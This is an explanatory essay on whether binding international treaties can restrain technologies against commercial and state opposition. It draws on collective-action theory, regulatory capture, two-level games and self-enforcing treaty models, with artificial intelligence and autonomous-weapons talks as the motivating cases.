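# Can binding international regulation overcome commercial and state interests? Historical precedents for restraining technology, and their bearing on AI

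## What it means for a treaty to restrain a technology

Governments have tried to restrain technology by treaty for more than 150 years. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count over 15 meetings of the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, on weapons from exploding bullets to submarines. Later treaties covered nuclear arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and tobacco. Some agreements changed what factories made and what armies carried, but others never took effect or held only until a major member left. Binding regulation means rules that a treaty legally obliges a state to follow and to impose on its own firms and agencies. The question is whether such rules can prevail against those who stand to lose by them.

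Commercial and state interests usually stand in the way of restraining a technology. Firms, their owners and their workers expect profit from making or using it, and governments expect military, economic or political advantage. Artificial intelligence currently attracts both interests. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, and that the United States and China are investing in it for that reason. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that the companies building the most capable general-purpose systems can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

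Restraining a technology by treaty is difficult because the governments that gain from the technology have to agree, and those governments listen to the firms that profit from it. In domestic law a majority can impose a rule on a minority, so a chemical company has to obey a law it opposed. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) describes international rules as bargains among sovereign equals. With few exceptions, these rules bind only states that have consented, so a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out.

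A country can also gain by staying out of a treaty and free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. If it goes on making a banned chemical, it still benefits from the cleaner air that its neighbours' restraint produces, and it may win their customers too. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) describes one school of thought in which treaties are a collective good that every state wants but none wants to contribute to disproportionately.

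### From the conference to the factory

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the procedure for making treaties. According to a short guide from the International Trade Centre, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the Convention codifies customary law that was already binding. Opponents of a rule have a chance to stop it at almost every stage the Convention describes, and at one earlier stage.

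That earlier stage is the mandate, in which governments authorise their delegates to negotiate a text. The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, have been stuck at this stage for years. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others stopped any move toward binding rules in 2021. The expert group's later mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the result would be binding. The text under discussion in 2026 was still non-binding, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters.

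The members met again in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the final bargaining ran past four in the morning (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final document (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), so the members settled on "elaborate". They are to work toward an instrument by 2028, but have not decided its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. Ziegler's title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), is more accurate, since the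 members still have no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

States do not have to negotiate treaties by consensus, however. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all came out of forums without a consensus requirement (Human Rights Watch, 2021). But an outvoted government can ignore the result, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. No nuclear-armed state, for example, has joined the ban on nuclear weapons.

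A government can also win a negotiation without blocking a rule, by bargaining it down until it requires no change from that government and then agreeing to it. Raustiala describes the "slowest boat" problem, in which states that write their own obligations can set the standard at a level they already meet.

A state that signs a treaty requiring ratification expresses only a willingness to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

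A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it when it ratifies. The time between signing and ratification lets a government seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws, but it also gives an industry that failed to get its way in the negotiations another chance to lobby its own government. The United States signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which covers genetic resources used by farming, biotechnology and drug companies, but did not ratify it. Raustiala reports that the US government feared the convention would undermine the intellectual property protection it was securing in trade talks. A state that does ratify may still attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies how a provision applies to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

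The treaty then has to enter into force. Negotiators normally write a threshold for this into the text. Without one, every negotiating state must consent first, which gives each a veto. The wait can be long even for an uncontroversial text. Delegates adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it took effect in January 1980.

A treaty in force binds the state, but companies and military units answer to national law. The government therefore has to implement the treaty through statutes, licences, orders and penalties. Suppose a treaty bans a refrigerant gas. Parliament makes unlicensed production an offence, a ministry issues quotas that shrink each year, customs officers check cargoes, and eventually a plant manager shuts down a production line. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking the treaty, but the company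 that owns the plant can still lobby for an exemption, a later deadline or an understaffed inspectorate.

Restraint can also fail by accident, because governments control their armed forces imperfectly. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying to avoid bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended.

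Governments know that others may cheat or blunder, so they want ways to verify compliance, from satellites to on-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provide for inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to verify the limits on missiles and missile defences that they agreed in the 1970s. Militaries often resist inspection even when they accept the limit itself, because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also discover weaknesses.

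Withdrawal is the last chance for a treaty's opponents. A state may leave only as the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows, but many treaties contain an exit clause that lets members withdraw legally. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019. Exit clauses probably make governments more willing to sign, but they also let an industry or general staff that failed to block a treaty wait for a friendlier government.

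### What a rule can limit

A treaty can restrict a technology at several stages. Limits on research are the rarest, and most treaties have none. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on bioethics is an exception because it prohibits creating human embryos for research. Lamberth and Scharre note that none of the arms agreements of the industrial age tried to stop the spread of chemistry or of the internal combustion engine.

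Limits on production are more common. The 1987 ozone treaty, for example, restricts how much of certain chemicals a country may make. Limits on possession go further by covering what already exists, as the 1997 mine treaty does by obliging its members to destroy their stockpiles. Limits on quantity cap how many a country may keep, as the 2010 New START treaty did for American and Russian nuclear warheads and launchers. Limits on transfer govern who may receive the technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-armed members may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone. Limits on use can leave production and stockpiling unrestricted. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited poison gas in war but left members free to manufacture it.

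What a treaty restricts determines who will oppose it. A ban on production hurts factory owners. A ban on use costs manufacturers little, since the army may go on buying, but it requires commanders to hold back when they most need the weapon. Maritime law once required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but found that doing so left its submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. A limit on transfer, however, can suit states and firms that already own the technology and would like fewer competitors.

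A treaty can ban particular applications of a technology or control the technology itself, and the choice is harder when the technology has both civilian and military uses. Civilians don't need anti-personnel mines, but many need reactors, vaccine laboratories and computer chips. Banning one application leaves the underlying technology available, which makes cheating easier, while controlling the technology burdens every lawful user. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity in this respect. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is unworkable, but that limits on particular applications might be possible.

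### Four tests

A treaty's effectiveness is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Compliance, in the definition by the political scientist Oran Young that Simmons quotes, occurs when a subject's actual behaviour conforms to the behaviour prescribed. Raustiala shows that a rule can have high compliance and little effect, or the reverse. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set catch quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. In Los Angeles, the air became much cleaner even though the city still failed to comply with the federal ozone limit. In the late 1980s it could exceed that limit on 180 days a year, and the estimate for 1999 was under 60.

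Scholars disagree about how much a good record of compliance proves, so each case has to face four questions instead.

One test of a treaty is whether it required a real sacrifice. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 emissions. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that this baseline predated the collapse of the Soviet economy, so Russia had already made huge reductions before it promised any. A ban on nuclear weapons likewise requires very little of a country that never planned to build one, so the sacrifice should be measured for whoever had the most to lose.

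Evidence that a treaty changed conduct has to come from ships, factories and arsenals, because a new statute proves only that a legislature passed it. Official figures can also be unreliable. The Soviet Union, for example, systematically falsified its whale catches to appear compliant. Even without falsification, compliance can be hard to judge. Simmons observes that treaty texts often allow a range of readings, and that governments can be deliberately ambiguous about what they are doing.

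Conduct can change after a treaty for reasons unrelated to it. In the 1990s, pollution across the former Soviet Union fell to levels that complied with many environmental agreements, but it fell because output had collapsed. To separate the effect of a rule from other causes, an analyst needs either a natural experiment or a careful guess at what would have happened without the rule. Raustiala gives an example of such an experiment from American roads. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. Most people drove much as before, so the old limit had restrained only a minority. Treaties seldom offer such clear evidence, so claims about what they caused rest on judgement, and some of those judgements are much better supported than others.

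Another test is whether the change lasted. A rule that is easy to follow in peacetime can become very hard to follow in war, and an industry that was failing when its government signed may recover. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 gas protocol on the stated condition that it would cease to bind them if any country failed to comply. This test is a matter of degree, because a limit that collapses after thirty years has still restrained the technology for that time.

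The table sets out the cases by date, with the interest that had most reason to resist.

| Technology or trade | Year | Main interest opposed | Scope of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | Treaties from 1817 | Slave traders, planters and their governments | Transport and sale of enslaved people |
| Warships and nuclear missiles | 1922; 1972–2010 | Rival armed forces | Numbers, tonnage, whole classes of weapon |
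| Poison gas | 1925; 1993 | Armies | Use; later also development, production and possession |
| Whaling | 1946; 1982 | Whaling fleets and their governments | Catch quotas; later a halt to commercial catches |
| Nuclear technology | 1946 (proposal); 1968 | States with the bomb or wanting it | International ownership (proposed); transfer and acquisition of weapons |
| Biological weapons | 1972 | Military weapons programmes | Development, production and possession |
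| Pollution from ships | From 1973 | Shipowners and shipping states | Discharges, equipment and emissions |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1987 | Chemical producers | Production, consumption and trade |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Armies | Use and transfer |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | Armies | Use, production, possession and transfer |
| Tobacco | 2003 | Cigarette makers | Advertising, packaging, taxation and sale |
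| Plastics | Talks from 2022 | Petrochemical firms and oil-producing states | In dispute: production, or waste only |

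## Why regulated industries usually prevail, and when they do not

Industries that a treaty would restrict often win over their own governments, even when the treaty would help far more people than it hurts. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group usually won't act together to further a common interest. Many social scientists had assumed they would. Everyone in the group gets a collective good, such as a tax cut or a cleaner river, whether or not they helped to secure it, so each member does better by free-riding, even if all of them agree on the goal.

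Suppose a proposed rule would cost each of five firms $200 million and would be worth $30 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so the country would be $2 billion better off. Suppose also that a $50 million campaign would decide the vote. Any one firm could pay for the whole campaign to block the rule and still come out $150 million ahead, but no citizen would spend $50 million to gain $30. The public could raise the same sum if everyone gave 50 cents, but one person's 50 cents makes practically no difference to the result, and a person who keeps it still gets the $30 if the rule passes.

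Olson expressed this as a condition. Let V be the value of the collective good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the group's gain that goes to one member. That member has reason to pay the full cost alone if F is greater than C/V. For the firms, the collective good is the defeat of the rule. Their C/V is $50 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.05, and each firm's F is 0.2, four times the threshold. For the public, C/V is about 0.017 and each person's F is one hundred-millionth, which is below the threshold by a factor of more than a million.

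Firms have a free-rider problem too, but a milder one. A firm lobbying alone stops spending when another dollar would return it less than a dollar. If it receives a fifth of the industry's gain, it stops while another dollar would still save the industry almost five. When firms differ in size, the largest pays a disproportionate share of the cost and the smaller ones benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. So an industry may lobby less than would be best for it and still be the only side lobbying. The companies that build frontier AI are also few enough to lobby in this way.

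Large groups organise when something compels their members to contribute or rewards them individually. Olson thought most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership, and that big pressure groups owe their size to their other activities and lobby only as a by-product. He also said his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organisations. This exception is important here because such organisations led the campaigns against the slave trade and landmines.

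### What industries want from the state

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers would organise more successfully than consumers.

Stigler listed four favours an industry may seek: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, controls on rival or complementary products, and fixed prices. Firms often choose a barrier over cash, since newcomers would claim a share of the cash. He estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash.

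Voters tolerate such arrangements because each one costs them little and learning about it takes effort. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes determined enemies of them, and cannot win office on the support of voters who mildly object to one of the favours. Industries can also supply the money and organised votes that parties need.

Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. By the early 1930s, every American state limited their size and weight, and the railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Both railways and farmers influenced the limits. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and trucks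 therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

The railways used regulation against a newer technology that threatened them. An industry can therefore support restraining a competitor's technology.

Stigler's wider claim, that industries nearly always acquire their own regulation, went beyond his evidence. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained state licensing earlier, and described those results as "not robust". An otherwise appreciative essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. If the claim were true, the many rules that industries opposed but failed to stop would be hard to explain.

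### When regulation wins

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson divided policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many, and he expected each combination to produce a different kind of politics.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Client politics | Oil import quotas |
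| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Railways against truckers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | State pensions |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Pollution limits on factories |

Stigler's account fits client politics best. The five-firm example and many treaties that restrain a technology belong to entrepreneurial politics, because their costs fall on a particular industry or armed service while their benefits are spread over the public. The US Congress passed a series of such rules in the 1960s and 1970s, on car safety, air pollution and water pollution, although by Olson's reasoning they should seldom pass.

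Wilson's explanation was that political entrepreneurs take up the cause of an unorganised public and gain votes, reputation or personal satisfaction in return. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry's safety record. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Congress passed a national car safety law that year. Nader had his own reasons to campaign, so motorists did not have to organise themselves first.

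A disaster can give a policy entrepreneur the public attention that a campaign would otherwise have to buy. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of his bill. In July the press reported that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad, had stayed off the American market because an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it. By October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The scandal helped the parts of Kefauver's bill that dealt with the danger in the news, but his main proposals on high drug prices, the issue he had started with, did not become law.

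*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, examines the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject few voters follow. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, and attributed this more to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators than to campaign donations. The last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

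A study of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports the same conclusion. According to American Affairs, Mark A. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber took a position and found that it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Issues that unite businesses are often ones that voters notice, so unity may be a sign that an industry is likely to lose.

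Regulators cannot rely on public attention, though. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) notes that voters can follow only a few issues at once. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (Morgan and Ibsen) describes how businesses also work to keep issues out of public view. Businesses can win even when the public is paying attention. Swiss companies lost a popular vote on executive pay, but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Fading attention is a particular problem for treaties, because the public may be following when a conference opens but have moved on by the time officials are writing exemptions.

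Divisions within an industry can do more lasting damage to its position. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government decided to impose structural reforms on large banks. Culpepper reports that once the banks expected the reforms, they stopped defending their common interests, and each focused on how the reforms would affect its own business. The government could then play them off against one another.

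Some firms gain from a rule and support it. The economist Bruce Yandle gave this pattern its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the laws kept because they closed legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

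The bootleggers of a technology treaty may be makers of a substitute, or large firms that can meet a standard more cheaply than their competitors. An opponent can also become a supporter, as the chemical company DuPont did during the ozone negotiations. But a firm that backs a rule for profit will also try to shape it for profit. Yandle thought a carefully built regulation could suppress competition while the public believed it served only the public interest.

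### Telling capture from influence

Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. People often cite Stigler for the idea, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected that scholars often assert capture without proving it, concluding that an industry must have controlled its regulator because the industry did well. Carpenter and Moss wanted scholars to state what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge, and to show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted. Scholars should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

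American drug regulation shows why the test is useful. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman's point that a large, established company can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective much more easily than a small innovator can. That advantage alone does not show that large companies captured the FDA. The industry had fought Kefauver's bill, so its advantage under the law is poor evidence that it designed the law, and showing that large companies later bent the FDA's decisions in their favour would take separate evidence. The same caution applies to a treaty from which some firms profit.

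Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. Stigler's readers often concluded that regulation should be abolished, but if most capture is weak, repairing the rule makes more sense.

The hardest part of the test is showing that lobbying changed the outcome. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to do this in *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy* (2019), using the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 per cent of all recorded lobbying spending at the time (DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate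 Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds*).

Meng and Rode needed to find out which companies expected to gain from the bill and which expected to lose, without relying on what the companies said. They used a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether the bill would pass. According to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, they checked how each lobbying firm's share price moved when the odds of passage rose. A rise indicated that investors expected the firm to gain, and a fall indicated that they expected it to lose. Meng and Rode then compared these estimates with lobbying records and found that firms with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying.

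According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, firms likely to gain from the climate bill outspent those likely to lose, but the losers' spending was more effective. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent. They put the expected climate damage from that drop of 13 percentage points at $60 billion.

The estimated drop in the bill's chances comes from a game-theoretic model of lobbying as a contest, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data, and it concerns a single bill. Olson's contrast between a few firms and a scattered public cannot explain the drop by itself, because companies lobbied on both sides. Meng and Rode suggested that the companies that stood to lose may have been better organised or better informed, but said that their data could not settle the matter (Skeptical Science's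 *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Still, the result is good evidence that industry opposition can substantially reduce a bill's chances without making its defeat certain. The study also found that giving free permits to carefully chosen firms could have improved the bill's chances (emLab). Such permits amount to a side payment under domestic law.

### The veto at home

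The bill's failure also mattered abroad. After the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, the United States pledged to cut its emissions by about 17 per cent from their 2005 level by 2020, and tied the pledge to the legislation it expected Congress to pass. American negotiators could promise only what they thought Congress would accept, and Congress then failed to pass the bill.

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) described this as a two-level game, in which a national leader negotiates both with foreign governments and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and each side's constituents decide at Level II whether to ratify it. Putnam used "ratify" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the agreement, so a trade union can defeat ratification by refusing to cooperate with an agreed austerity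 programme.

The central idea is the win-set, the set of all possible agreements that would gain enough support at home. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose two countries are negotiating a cut in the production of a chemical. The first would ratify any cut of at least 30 per cent, and the second any cut of up to 50 per cent, so they can agree on any cut from 30 to 50 per cent. Chemical companies in the second country can narrow this range by lobbying their own legislators, without taking part in the negotiations. If they persuade the legislators to reject anything above 35 per cent, a treaty is still possible, but a much weaker one. If they lower the limit to 25 per cent, no treaty is possible.

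A demanding ratification rule also shrinks the win-set. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Since each state has two senators, an industry that matters greatly to 17 states may be able to block a treaty that most Americans support. Domestic approval is an obstacle outside democracies too. In Putnam's example, the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution in 1930 gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

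A government can have an advantage in bargaining when few possible agreements would win approval at home. During the talks on the Panama Canal treaty, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. Governments therefore have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, and their partners cannot always tell when they do.

Domestic opposition can also make a government break its word without meaning to, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Other governments could have foreseen this with the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 anyway, but never sent it to the Senate. Putnam argued that the fear of involuntary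 defection can be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of deliberate cheating, since a government gains little by making concessions to a partner that cannot deliver.

Foreign pressure can also help a treaty by strengthening people at home who already want the policy. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil. Each policy already had supporters in its own government, but they had been losing the argument. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to accept it reluctantly. American officials sometimes asked foreign negotiators to press the United States harder on oil imports.

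Putnam concluded that the policies would very probably not have gone ahead on the same scale and timetable without the summit, and that foreign demands would have failed without domestic supporters. A treaty on a technology likewise has a better chance if a health ministry, a rival industry or part of the armed forces already wants the restraint. Even then, opponents of the treaty can win delays. President Carter did not approve lifting oil price controls until April 1979, and he scheduled completion for October 1981, after the next presidential election.

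## Why states leave each other to pay, and what makes a treaty hold

A government that has overcome opposition at home may still prefer to stay out of a treaty and let other governments do the work. Olson's reasoning about firms and citizens applies to states too, but states are harder to compel. A parliament can tax people for a cleaner river that few of them would pay for voluntarily. International courts can put pressure on a state, but no institution can enforce compliance for the good of all, as the economist Scott Barrett noted in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999).

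Goodwill has not been enough to make states cut their carbon dioxide emissions. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting global emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the target on their own, and none did. Global emissions had risen 32 per cent by 2004, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). A country that cut its emissions paid the whole cost and received only a small part of the benefit.

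Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if everyone had cooperated. Barrett concluded that a treaty on such a problem has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers keeping the treaty to leaving it, given how the others would respond. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the two conditions economists use: no member can gain by leaving, and no outsider can gain by joining.

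### A treaty among ten states

Suppose ten identical states are deciding whether to stop making a harmful product. Each state that stops bears a cost c = 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b = 1. A state that stops alone has a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If all ten stop, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65.

Now suppose some of them form a treaty and decide together whether to stop. With k members, each gets k × b − c, so stopping is worthwhile only if k × b is at least c. The smallest such k is four. Three members would each lose 0.5, so they would not stop. Four members would each gain 0.5, and none would want to leave, because the other three would then resume and the departing state's gain would fall to zero.

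A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining. It gets the full 4 from the members' restraint by staying out, so it stays out. If five states did join, any one of them could leave and expect the other four to stay in. The treaty therefore settles at four members, who gain 2 between them, while the six outsiders gain 24. The total of 26 is 40 per cent of what the ten states would gain if all of them joined.

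Raising the benefit makes this shortfall worse. If b is 2, two members are enough to make stopping worthwhile, and no third state joins. The total gain is 33 out of a possible 165, or 20 per cent. Members of a small treaty stay in because the others would abandon restraint if one left. When restraint is worth more, a smaller group will carry on after one member leaves, so each state has less to lose by leaving. Barrett drew the same "depressing" conclusion from his own models, that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains.

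With b at 2, for instance, a third member could leave knowing that the remaining two would still find restraint worthwhile. Adding states has a similar effect. If a hundred states share the problem and b and c keep their original values, the treaty still stops at four members and delivers 4 per cent of the possible gain. Barrett first published the theory, with more elaborate models, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and found that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he concluded that a few treaties succeed but most do not appreciably change what states do.

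### Penalties, thresholds and payments

Members can make staying out less attractive by restricting trade with outsiders. Suppose each member imposes a loss of 0.5 on each outsider and, for now, that the member loses nothing by doing so. The table shows what one state gets, depending on how many others have already joined.

| Others already in | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out, no penalty | Gain from staying out, with penalty |
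|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

If four others have joined, a state still does better outside. If five have joined, it is indifferent, and once six have, it does better by joining. Each new member also adds to the penalty on those still outside, so membership can tip from seven to all ten. With all ten in, no state suffers the penalty, and none wants to leave because its gain would fall from 6.5 to 4.5.

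The treaty could still get stuck at four members, however. A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it, can get it past the tipping point. If the clause requires seven states, a government risks nothing by ratifying early, because the treaty won't bind it unless six others ratify too. Once seven have ratified, the other three will want to join. The ozone treaty combined such a clause with a threat of trade sanctions, and Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that this combination may sustain full cooperation if the threat is believable.

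A threshold without a penalty is weaker. Suppose the ten states agreed that their treaty would take effect only if all of them joined. Each would get 6.5 if they all joined, and nothing if one refused and the clause held. But the other nine could rewrite the clause and go ahead, gaining 5.5 each, and the state that refused would get 9. Thresholds are still common. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation*, asked why governments that know they will be tempted to free-ride would bind themselves with one. In their model, the states choose the threshold themselves, and only some of them join the resulting treaty.

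Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example without a penalty, a fifth state loses 2.5 by joining, while the four existing members gain 4 between them from its restraint. They could pay it 2.5 and still gain. But each of the four would then get about 0.9 inside the treaty and could get 4 by leaving, if the other four members kept to it. Barrett concluded that side payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain, because the payers must also be held to their promise.

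Payments work better alongside a penalty. A fifth state then needs a payment of only 0.5 to be as well off inside the treaty as outside, and after the tipping point the other states join without being paid. Payments can also make a penalty fairer to a poor country that has little interest in the problem. This was one purpose of the ozone treaty's fund.

Trade penalties usually also hurt the country that imposes them, though. A tariff, for example, harms that country's consumers and importers. The heavier the penalty, the less believable the threat. The targets may also retaliate. If each outsider in the example also imposed a loss of 0.5 on each member, a country would be better off joining only once eight others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) showed in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that with equal retaliation, the tipping point is always more than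 half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out will therefore find it safer to stay out.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 600 students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. Each group could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, or link them so that contributors and free riders imposed tariffs on each other. In one version, any single player could force the link on the group. In another, the link took effect only if four of the five voted for it, and those four then had to contribute. When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups in the first version tried the link, but fewer than half got everyone to contribute reliably. Three-quarters of the groups in the second version tried it, and they succeeded. With larger gains from trade, 15 of the 19 groups that tried the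 link in the first version succeeded, as did almost all of the 19 that tried it in the second. Students playing for a few euros may behave very differently from governments, but the experiment supports putting a threshold in the treaty before threatening anyone with tariffs.

### What the model leaves out

Real states are unequal, which can help or hinder a treaty. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) cites later work by Barrett and others in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger treaties that achieve more. The 2026 paper on payoff allocation, however, describes a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large treaties are stable only if they include countries that contribute little. Unequal states also respond differently to penalties. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner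 and Pethig (2015) found that a threatened embargo could secure a treaty in some cases but was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive in others.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with one cost and one benefit. It therefore leaves out domestic lobbying, which can make the cost look larger or smaller than it is for the country as a whole.

Norms also help treaties hold. States generally think they should keep the treaties they have ratified, and a government that breaks one may find it harder to make agreements later. Barrett accepted that this harm to its reputation is real. But the fear of such harm does much less to bring in a state that never ratified, and a member can usually end its obligation by giving notice and withdrawing.

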